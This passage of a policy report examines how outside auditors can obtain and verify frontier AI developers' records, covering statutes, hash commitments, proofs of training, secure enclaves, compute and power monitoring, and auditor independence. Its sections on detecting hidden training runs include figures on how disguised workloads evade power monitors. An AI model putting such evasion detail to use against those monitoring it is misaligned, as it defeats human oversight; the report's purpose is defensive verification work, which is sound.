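Auditors rarely read everything. If 1% of a developer's test transcripts contain a certain fault, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty transcript. Six people could read that many in a few days if the transcripts were short. But if the fault appears in only one transcript in 100,000, a sample of the same size has about a 0.3% chance of including one, and some of the most serious failures may be that rare.

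A small team can therefore do useful work if it chooses its questions well. METR needed about 11 weeks to reach a view on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, a question that involved much of the company. It could not also have checked the company's cybersecurity, biological weapons tests and incident handling in that time. Krell's claim is right if "audit" means examining the whole developer, but it is not a reason to dismiss what the six people find.

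Krell wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. That would help, and so would publishing a list of the subjects the team had no time to examine. Without that list, readers may assume that the six evaluators, who had company laptops, would have noticed anything important.

### Checking the score from inside

An evaluator embedded at Anthropic, such as METR, would have a good chance of verifying a published score on a virology test. METR could ask for the hashes of the tested and released checkpoints without learning anything about the architecture. With tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams, it could probably read the complete logs and ask the staff who ran the test why they had discarded any runs. But the announced terms don't name these records, so METR would depend on what the internal tools contain.

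Searching the training data for test questions might be harder. The excluded subjects include customer data, though not training data in general. If Anthropic had trained the model on some customers' conversations, METR might be unable to search them for test questions that a customer may have pasted in. Anthropic could run that part of the search itself and attest to the result. METR could then publish whether the score held up, and Anthropic could not veto the report.

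SecureBio has more relevant expertise than METR for a virology test, but it has weaker rights. It is at Anthropic's lowest tier and needs permission to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the current review. Until then, Anthropic could let METR obtain the records and consult SecureBio about what they mean.

At OpenAI, the same score falls outside all four agreements. Apollo may see checkpoints, training data and test results, but only for questions about subversion. Transluce is studying alignment tests, METR a single training run, and Goodfire the internal workings of models during training. None of them would have the right to open the virology logs, even if they worked in the same office.

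## Access rights created by law or by settlement

A developer can't end an auditor's statutory access by declining to renew a contract. The statute applies to every company that meets its definition, including those that would never have invited an auditor, and a company that refuses can face a fine. But the auditor can demand only the records the statute covers. In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, but the requirement doesn't begin until 2028. In the EU, officials already have broad powers to obtain records, but auditors don't.

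### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and the European Commission supervises their developers. Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documentation that developers must keep, plus any other information it needs to check compliance. The documentation covers the training process, the type and origin of the data, the computing power used and, for models with systemic risk, the evaluation methods and results.

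If this information is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and require the developer to provide access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses, or that supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

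An outside auditor can use these powers only if the Commission appoints it. It can't start an evaluation itself, and Article 92 gives it no right to publish. The article mainly covers the model itself, so an auditor who wanted the logs of discarded test runs would probably need the Commission to request them under Article 91.

Developers can show that they meet the Act's duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test any model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches properly and finds no suitable evaluator. These evaluators could have extensive access to a model but still see few training or evaluation records. Meta declined to sign the code, but it must still answer requests under Articles 91 and 92.

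The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since 2 August 2026. Few investigations reach a decision within four months, so it is still unclear how much access Article 92 gives in practice.

### Annual audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies to hire an independent third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2028 if they have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the act requires the company to publish.

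The act doesn't list these materials, so the best guide to them is what the auditor has to check. A developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must summarise its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit covers compliance with the whole section, and an auditor can't tell whether a summary is misleading without the test logs behind the published results, so it has a strong argument for seeing them.

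The argument for access to training data is weaker. An auditor would have to explain why it needs the data to judge the developer's compliance, and the developer could reply that its framework doesn't mention the data. Records about bias or faulty medical advice would usually fall outside the audit. The act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

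The developer may require the auditor to read everything on company premises and may restrict copying and even note-taking. The act doesn't explicitly require these restrictions to be proportionate. A strict limit on notes would make it very hard to review thousands of transcripts.

The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may redact parts of the report but must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. The state agency and the attorney general can also request the report, but the act lets the developer redact their copies too.

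Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act's list of punishable violations includes failing to have an audit done but not refusing the auditor a particular record. The attorney general could argue that an audit done without the necessary records doesn't meet the act's requirements, and a court would have to decide. The auditor must describe in its report the information it reviewed, so readers could learn that it never saw certain records, such as logs.

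The maximum fine for a first violation is about what Brundage and colleagues expect one moderate audit to cost. A large developer could easily afford the fine, though it might worry more about the publicity and about larger fines in later years.

### California and New York stop short of a duty

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. However, the law expressly does not require a developer to hire one of these auditors, so a developer can still keep every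 record private.

SB 813 gives developers a modest reason to volunteer for audits. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version would have created a dedicated commission and two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety.

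The second law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates the auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits that assess controls needed to comply with state law. Their reports must disclose any material gaps in their access, and they must keep the documents that support their results for ten years. An auditor could hardly keep those documents if the developer had banned it from copying anything, as Illinois allows developers to do. If California later makes frontier audits compulsory, it will need to decide whether the duty to keep documents overrides a developer's ban on copying.

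New York considered requiring outside audits in its RAISE Act but dropped the requirement. The original bill would have made large developers hire outside auditors and report to the attorney general each year, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It gives a new office in the state's financial regulator the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements, which could make more test results public, but it is not clear that a power to require reports would let the office send in auditors.

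### Licensed verifiers in the federal bill

The strongest access terms in any of these American texts are in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Congress has not passed. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It had not advanced by 10 September (MLex, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of outside check. The first is an annual compliance audit like the one in Illinois, except that the auditor could demand records, systems and access to staff as well as materials. The audit requirement would apply to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It would therefore cover a well-funded startup with few customers, which the Illinois requirement would not.

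The second check would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. They would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would judge whether their safeguards were good enough, not merely whether they had followed their own framework. It would work like this:

1. An organisation applies to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, describing its methods, staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary must find that it is independent of the AI industry.
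2. The developer hires the organisation and gives it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Any security restrictions must be "narrowly tailored" to protect secrets.
3. At least every six months, the organisation sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The report describes any material limits on access.
4. If the organisation decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it tells the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, at first for up to 45 days.

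A verification organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. It would therefore have good reason to read the logs instead of accepting an attestation. It might also recommend more fixes than a model needs, to protect itself.

A developer that broke the audit rules, for example by withholding a record, could be fined up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. The US attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance. A court order would be more useful to the auditor than a fine because it could give the auditor access to the records.

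The bill would also override closely related state laws, including the one in Illinois. If Congress passed it in early 2027, the federal audits would begin in early 2028, about when the Illinois audits are due to start. But if Congress kept the override and dropped the audit requirement, as New York's legislature did with its own, there might be no US law requiring a frontier developer to admit an auditor.

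| Measure | Status in 2026 | Who checks | Records within reach | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The Commission or experts it appoints | Technical documents, other necessary information, the model and source code | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines from August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Evaluators the developer engages | Mainly the model | None for declining to sign | 2025 |
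| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | An independent auditor | Materials reasonably necessary to check compliance | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted | Designated verifiers, if a developer hires one | Whatever the parties agree | None for refusing an audit | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted | Registered auditors | No right of access for auditors | Removal of an auditor from the registry | Registration from January 2029 |
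| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | No required auditor | Published frameworks and reports | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Compliance auditors and licensed verifiers | Necessary records, staff and systems | $1 million per violation per day | At least a year after enactment |

Nobody has yet enforced an audit duty under the American measures, because the Illinois duty has not taken effect and the laws in California and New York don't require audits.

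### What OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general

Public officials can also obtain rights by negotiating with a single company. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit foundation. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California's signed a memorandum of understanding.

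The resulting commitments include a board observer seat for Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee. They also require OpenAI to give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its corporate governance. This notice would help the attorney general respond to an attempt to weaken the committee, but OpenAI could release several models without making any change that requires notice.

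These rights belong to Kolter and a public official, so an outside auditor can't enforce them. An auditor could give the committee or an attorney general a list of records worth requesting, and either might hire the auditor as an expert. Attorneys general can also investigate charities under their ordinary powers, but their right to demand a document doesn't automatically let an outside expert publish its contents.

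The FTC's 2019 privacy settlement with Facebook required an independent assessor to review the company's privacy programme every two years and barred the assessor from relying primarily on management's assertions. An AI settlement could use similar terms and explicitly cover training and evaluation records. But officials first need leverage, such as a suspected violation or an approval the company wants, and the terms would bind only the company that settled.

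### The case for compulsory access

The best argument for a legal duty to give auditors access is that careless companies, which have the most to hide, can refuse when access is voluntary. A legal duty also protects auditors who already have access. METR worried about losing future invitations while drafting its Hugging Face report, and an auditor has less reason to worry about this if the law guarantees that somebody will audit the company every year.

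The statutes still leave gaps. The Illinois audit duty, for example, would not apply to a developer with a powerful model and $400 million in revenue. But a law with exceptions still applies to large companies that would refuse to grant auditors access by contract, so the gaps are a reason to improve the thresholds more than to rely on voluntary access.

Supporters also want every developer to face the same terms. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Congressman Scott Peters favoured uniform standards over a "fifty-state patchwork". Common terms would make reports easier to compare, and no company would lose business to a rival by accepting an audit. But a developer that would otherwise give auditors more access could decide to offer only the legal minimum. METR's contract with Anthropic lets the company's employees speak freely to METR, while the Illinois act doesn't mention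 interviews. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by stating that developers may agree to more.

### The case against it

Laws can fall behind the technology. Bucknall and colleagues cite a rate at which the computing power a model needs halves every eight months. If that continues, a developer could match a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model from July 2026 with about a fifth as much computing by January 2028, and its new model would not count as a frontier model under Illinois law. The federal bill would require officials to review its thresholds every two years but would let them only raise the thresholds. General wording such as "reasonably necessary" will stay useful longer, because an auditor can apply it to kinds of records that don't exist yet.

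A second objection is that audits will become a formality. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. This is an improvement, but each company writes its own framework, so a company that promised very little could comply fully and remain dangerous. The Illinois auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, which helps somewhat. The federal verifiers would answer the objection better because they would judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

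There may also be too few qualified auditors. The trade group BSA | The Software Alliance argues that California is creating an auditing regime before the supporting infrastructure exists, MLex reports. The shortage is serious, since even six METR staff could examine only part of Anthropic's work at a time. But few companies meet the thresholds, the Illinois auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and a guaranteed market would give people a reason to train as auditors. The greater danger is that developers will hire firms that are good at paperwork but can't interpret a test transcript. Illinois tries to prevent this by requiring auditors to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety.

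The final concern is security, because an auditor that serves several developers could hold secrets from all of them and become an attractive target. OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued for federal rules partly because they could set consistent standards for assessors' security and access to sensitive information. Illinois addresses the risk by allowing on-site review and by exempting auditors' working papers held by the state from public records requests. On-site review already keeps files on the developer's premises, so a ban on ordinary notes would add little protection.

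### Do private contracts prepare the ground for law?

Auditors and developers are already learning through contracts how long a review takes, which records matter and how to handle redactions. Legislators can adopt what works. The connection between these contracts and the law is unusually direct in Illinois, where auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Few such standards exist for frontier AI, so courts and auditors may look at what METR, Apollo Research and others have done under contract.

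But weak practices can enter the law in the same way. If most contracts give auditors only selected transcripts, a developer could argue in 2028 that providing complete logs goes beyond accepted practice. Companies could also cite their contracts or the voluntary White House accord to argue that Congress should wait.

OpenAI and Anthropic have worked voluntarily with outside evaluators for years, and both companies supported the Illinois law and the two California laws. This is some evidence that experience with auditors makes developers more willing to accept legal requirements, though they may also support laws because the terms suit them. New York's audit requirement still failed, and California's SB 813 was weakened in the legislature. On balance, voluntary contracts seem more likely to help legislation than to delay it, provided that auditors publish both the access they requested and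 the access they received.

### Demanding the records behind the virology score

Suppose an Illinois auditor wants to check a published virology score in 2028. The score would probably fall within the audit if the developer used the test to assess whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The auditor could ask for the hashes of the tested and released checkpoints to confirm that the published assessment describes the model on sale. The auditor would also have a good claim to the complete logs, because a developer that discarded high scores and published a low one could be misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

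The searchable training-data inventory would be harder to obtain. If the training data contained the test questions, the model would probably score higher and look more dangerous than it was. The developer could argue that this error would only make its report too cautious, so the auditor does not need the data to rule out false reassurance. That argument would fail if the developer had dismissed a worrying score by claiming that the model had memorised the answers, because the auditor would then need to search the data to check that claim.

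In Europe, the Commission can now request all three records if it needs them to check compliance, and can appoint an expert to evaluate the model. A federal verifier could also demand the records and question the staff who ran the test, but only if Congress passes the bill. Until the Illinois audits begin, an American auditor who wants the logs will usually need the developer's consent.

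## How an auditor can tell that the records are genuine and complete

A statute or contract may require a developer to hand over its test logs, but the developer still prepares the files. Before relying on the records, an auditor has to check whether anyone has altered them and whether any are missing. If an engineer changes a score in a log from 62% to 12%, the edited file still opens normally. If someone deletes three runs with unwelcome results, an auditor who sees only the remaining files has no reason to ask about them.

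Selective reporting happens. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that one leading developer tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and then published the top scorer. An auditor who only checked the published score for alterations would find nothing wrong.

### Hashes and dated commitments

Engineers can compute a hash, the kind of short string that identifies a checkpoint, for any file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and with a good method nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share one. A developer can therefore commit itself to a record by giving its hash to somebody else on a known date:

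1. When a test run ends, the developer's software hashes each file, first adding a secret random string to short ones. Without that string, an outsider could hash "12%", "13%" and so on until one matched.
2. The software joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one string remains. This structure is a hash tree, and the last string is its root.
3. The developer signs the root and sends it to the auditor or to a public log, which records the date. The root reveals nothing useful about the files.
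4. Months later, the auditor requests one file, hashes it and combines the result with the neighbouring hashes. If this produces the same root, nobody has changed the file since the date of the commitment.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed a signed hash tree for training records. Checking such records requires little data. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof, and notes that public logs of this kind already protect billions of website security certificates.

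A developer could link all three records in the virology example in one entry per test run. The entry would contain hashes of the checkpoint, the training-data inventory and the transcripts, plus a run number and the hash of the previous entry. Deleting an entry later would break the chain of hashes. But a developer could still see a bad result and never make the entry, so it should register each run before starting it. An auditor could then spot a registered run with no result.

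A commitment shows that a record has not changed since a certain date, but a developer could commit to a forged log. Committing within seconds of a run leaves less time for forgery. *AIBoMGen* (2026) goes further by proposing a neutral platform that records datasets, settings and outputs during training, though a frontier developer might reasonably worry about letting an outsider's software into its training system.

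Hashes also require exact matches. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that a small change in wording produces a very different hash even if the meaning stays the same. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that an inventory is the one the developer committed to, but not to find a reworded test question in it.

### Proving which data trained a model

An unaltered inventory may still leave out a dataset. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of the data that produced a set of weights. Many proposals rely on training being largely repeatable. Someone who starts from the same checkpoint and uses the same data, in the same order and with the same settings, should get nearly the same next checkpoint.

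*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains a scheme called proof of learning, in which the developer supplies a series of checkpoints and identifies the data it used between them. The auditor repeats some of these stretches of training and compares the results with the checkpoints. Repeating all of them would mean training the model again, and repeating even 1% takes a lot of computing for a frontier model. If the original run used 100,000 chips for 90 days, the auditor would need 1,000 similar chips for 90 days to repeat 1% of it.

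The developer must not know in advance which stretches the auditor will repeat, or it could falsify the others. *OVIG* (2026) addresses this by having the developer commit to its records before the stretches are chosen at random.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) shift most of the work of verification to the developer. Their software takes a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, hashes the data, and adds both to a signed chain. It also replays a random 1% of updates while training continues. An auditor can then check the chain without repeating the training. In tests, the system detected nearly every attempt to add, remove or swap enough data to poison a model.

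Smaller changes are more likely to escape detection. If 1% of updates are replayed, a single undeclared update has about a 1% chance of being detected, and the chance of detecting at least one reaches 95% only when there are about 300. The system also works only if the developer can't forge or modify the checking program. That is a strong assumption, because the program runs on the developer's own machines and the developer has excellent security engineers.

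Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need for some of this trust by letting a developer prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a particular model produced an output, that each training step used the committed data, or that a checkpoint reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs the auditor chose. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a design that would suit auditors well, in which the developer commits to its dataset and weights, then answers the auditor's questions about them with a proof that each answer is correct. This work is still at the prototype stage. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) also notes that proofs of training don't hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

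Post-training records are also hard to verify. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), Choi and colleagues' protocol doesn't work when the data is not fully known beforehand, as in reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts become training data. The paper also lists as an open problem how to prove that a model did not train on certain data, which an auditor would need to do to rule out leaked test questions. Liu and Sharma's system can check for such data, but they demonstrated it on pre-training.

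### Running checks without taking data away

A secure enclave lets an auditor test a model without seeing it and without showing the developer the test questions. The chip it runs on creates a signing key from secret numbers that the manufacturer built in. The enclave encrypts everything in its memory and signs a hash of the software it is running. The auditor and the developer each check that the hash matches the software they agreed on before the auditor sends in the questions and the developer sends in the model. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down. Trask and colleagues argue that, if the software inside is trustworthy, the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break these protections.

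*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial, a 2024 pilot in which the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used only the public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes even with everyone on the same call. Computation took about one minute, and the participants spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the test.

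In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that used real secrets. AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and neither could see its weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google couldn't see their prompts. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed.

In the pilot, AVERI still had to rely partly on Google, the company whose model it was testing. AVERI could not inspect all of the code that ran the model, because replacing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. Google's cloud also hosted the enclave, and Google's services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. An enclave run by an unrelated cloud provider would have been more convincing.

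An enclave test produces a new record that outsiders can trust, but does not authenticate an old one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the enclave publish a signed entry linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the result. A second enclave, which serves customers, would run the model only if the model's hash matched the one in that entry. Customers could then confirm that they were using the tested version without taking the developer's word for it.

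Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. Their paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of running the model on a GPU, but this seems to leave out the extra cost of the enclave. Its price table lists $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 on a GPU. They expect enclaves on GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

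| Method | Largest test described | Time or cost | Main obstacle for a frontier audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of each training update | 10 million parameters | Just under a second per update | Speed |
| Training Witnesses | 2 billion parameters on two GPUs | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | A checking program on the developer's machines |
| Attestable Audits | A compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model | About 48 times the cost of a GPU | Limited memory and slow processors |
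| Double-blind evaluation | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one H100 chip | Less than 5% extra computing, by NVIDIA's estimate, plus staff time | Models that need many linked chips |

Trask and colleagues say that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters, at least 500 times the size of the largest model in Liu and Sharma's tests. None of the enclave pilots searched a training dataset or examined old test logs. An auditor could in principle send a search program into an enclave that holds the dataset and receive only the number of matches, but this is still only a proposal. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluation and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

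### Drawing a random sample

An auditor can already check records by random sampling. If somebody has altered 1% of a large set of test logs, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered log, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. The size of the set hardly affects this chance, provided the set is much larger than the sample.

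The auditor must also recognise an altered log. If it notices only half of the alterations, the chance of catching one falls to about 78%, and it would need to check roughly 600 logs to get back to 95%. A careful forger would change the transcript, score and summary so that they agree. The auditor should therefore compare the log with something the forger could not easily change, such as a hash recorded earlier, or ask the same checkpoint the same question again. Models can give different answers to the same question, so one mismatch is only weak evidence of forgery.

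The calculation also assumes that the list of logs is complete. If the developer leaves every altered log off the list, the auditor could examine every log on it and find no alterations. The list should come from a source outside the testing team, such as the system that assigns jobs to chips. The developer should commit to the list before the auditor draws the sample.

### Comparing computing power with the logs

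An auditor can look for missing training runs by comparing the work in the logs with the work the developer's chips could have done. The formula for cloud customers in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve (utilisation) and the seconds they were active.

Suppose a developer ran 100,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, at 40% utilisation:

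100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

If the training logs add up to 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, about a fifth of the work is unaccounted for. There are many innocent explanations:

- Utilisation was lower than the auditor assumed. At 32%, the gap disappears.
- Some chips were idle or broken.
- Training crashed, and the developer had to repeat the work since the last checkpoint.
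- Some chips served customers, ran tests or generated training data.
- Staff ran small experiments or abandoned a run, and the main log omits them.
- The log leaves out calculations that the chips repeated to save memory.

The auditor should ask for records that would support the developer's explanation, such as repair tickets or crash reports. If the developer says it abandoned a run, the auditor may want to know why. An unexplained 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could train a substantial model, though that is below the Illinois threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

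Checking training logs against figures for the chips works only if those figures come from someone other than the people who wrote the logs. A cloud provider's billing data would be suitable if the provider had a reason to share it. A developer with its own data centre has no such provider, so researchers are studying whether electricity use could serve instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that power use alone isn't enough to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

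*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that looks for the regular rhythm of training in simulated power data. The method found at least 96% of runs that the operator had not tried to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing power to reach the same result.

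*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test on real hardware with 23.4 hours of electric current recordings. A monitor trained on permitted work detected all 188 episodes in which an operator alternated hidden training with that work, usually within a few seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate it would raise about 245 in 90 days, though one alarm is a poor basis for an estimate. If the operator secretly trains a model while the auditor is recording permitted work to train the monitor, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault, so the auditor would have to supervise that recording.

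*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another design, which would capture the data travelling through a cluster to show that no undeclared work ran there. The design doesn't cover undeclared chips, and a power meter can't find them either if they are in a building the auditor doesn't know about.

Comparing total computing power also won't reveal a discarded test. Suppose a model uses a trillion parameters to produce each token and writes 10,000 tokens to answer each of 1,000 questions. At the usual rough estimate of two operations per parameter per token, the test takes 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, less than a ten-millionth of the training run above. To find the test, the auditor would need the individual job records or somebody who remembers it.

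### What staff can add

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how states could check each other's AI development. It describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, whereas many technical tools still need to be built or tested. But a programme's success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and the usefulness of interviews depends on whether those people can lie convincingly.

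To hide a training run on thousands of chips, a company would probably need many engineers to stay silent, and any of them might talk. But one person could delete a test log alone, and then nobody else may know enough to report it.

An auditor can learn more from private interviews by asking about the runs before showing anyone the logs. It could ask several members of the testing team separately which runs crashed, which they discarded and why, then ask the engineers who maintain the cluster similar questions. If two people remember a run that is not on the list of runs, the auditor has something specific to investigate, though a single discrepancy may only be a lapse of memory.

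Staff also need a way to contact the auditor without going through a manager, and written protection from punishment for using it. A tip is most useful when it includes a date or a run number, because the auditor can check that detail against the list the developer committed to. The auditor may then be able to confirm the tip from records without naming the employee.

Signed attestations can fill some of the remaining gaps, much as OpenAI's agreement with Apollo uses them to confirm what staff have said informally. The wording should be hard to misunderstand, since a promise that testing was "thorough" is almost worthless. For example, a named manager could sign a statement that the attached list contains every run of the virology test on any version of the model between two dates, including crashed and discarded runs. The manager could still lie, but could not easily claim later to have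 misunderstood the question. If the manager refuses to sign, the auditor should report the refusal.

### Testing the virology records

The checkpoint is the easiest of the three records to verify. The auditor needs a hash that the developer committed to on the day of the test and a hash of the version now serving customers. The auditor should watch the developer compute the second hash or compute it with its own program, because the developer could otherwise copy the first. If the developer made no commitment at the time, the auditor can rerun the virology test on the stored checkpoint. A similar score would support the developer's account without proving that the files are identical.

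A commitment to the training-data inventory, made before training, would show that the developer has not since removed the test questions from it. The auditor would still have to search the inventory for paraphrases of those questions, and would need some assurance that no other data went into the model. At frontier scale, this assurance would have to come from job records, computing totals and interviews, because nobody has demonstrated a proof of training data on a model that large. The computing totals would not help much, because training on a few hundred questions adds so little to them.

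The logs need the most cross-checking because a forged or missing run could reverse the meaning of the published score. The auditor could compare the numbered list of runs with the cluster's job records, read a random sample of transcripts, interview the testing team and obtain the manager's signed statement. To deceive the auditor, a developer would then need consistent false evidence from several people or systems. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors can rule out serious deception only at the highest assurance level, which is not yet feasible. Even if every check agrees, the auditor should therefore report that it found no sign of missing runs, rather than that no runs were missing.

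## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even when the records are genuine, an auditor has to interpret them, and one that hopes to keep the developer as a client may favor the developer without noticing. Readers of the audit therefore need to know who chose the auditor, who pays it and what it could lose by reporting unfavorable findings.

### The parts of independence

An auditor can be independent of a developer in some respects and dependent in others:

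- money: whether the developer pays the auditor, and whether the amount depends on the findings
- selection: who picks the auditor
- dismissal: who can end the work early or decline to renew it
- other business: whether the auditor also advises the developer or helps sell its products
- staff movement: whether the auditor's employees came from the developer or hope to work there
- future access: whether the developer could shut the auditor out of its next model.

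Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite Enron as the standard warning against auditors doing other paid work for the companies they audit. The energy company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie add a problem particular to AI, which is that some of the best-qualified assessors used to work for AI companies and often can't sell their shares for some time after leaving. An evaluation firm that bans its staff from owning shares in clients might therefore have to exclude some of its best people from the work.

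### Refusing the fee

METR says on its website that it does not accept compensation for risk assessments, but that AI companies give it access to models and free usage. In a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR acknowledged that these benefits give it an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship" with the companies. METR lost $600,000 of donated credits to an attacker in March 2026, which suggests that the free usage is valuable.

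METR could ask donors to pay for that usage, but they can't buy it access to an unreleased model. As of September 2026, METR's website listed 22 risk assessments and marked 19 of them as partnerships with a developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had published the weights for anyone to download. METR can study such models without permission, but it needs a developer's invitation for most of its work.

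Developers also decide how much time an evaluator gets. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but got four, although a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says they often need at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Personal ties are harder to measure. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. These ties are a fair reason to read METR's work carefully, but they don't show that any particular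 finding was wrong. METR has also publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning more than once.

### Accenture's two jobs at Anthropic

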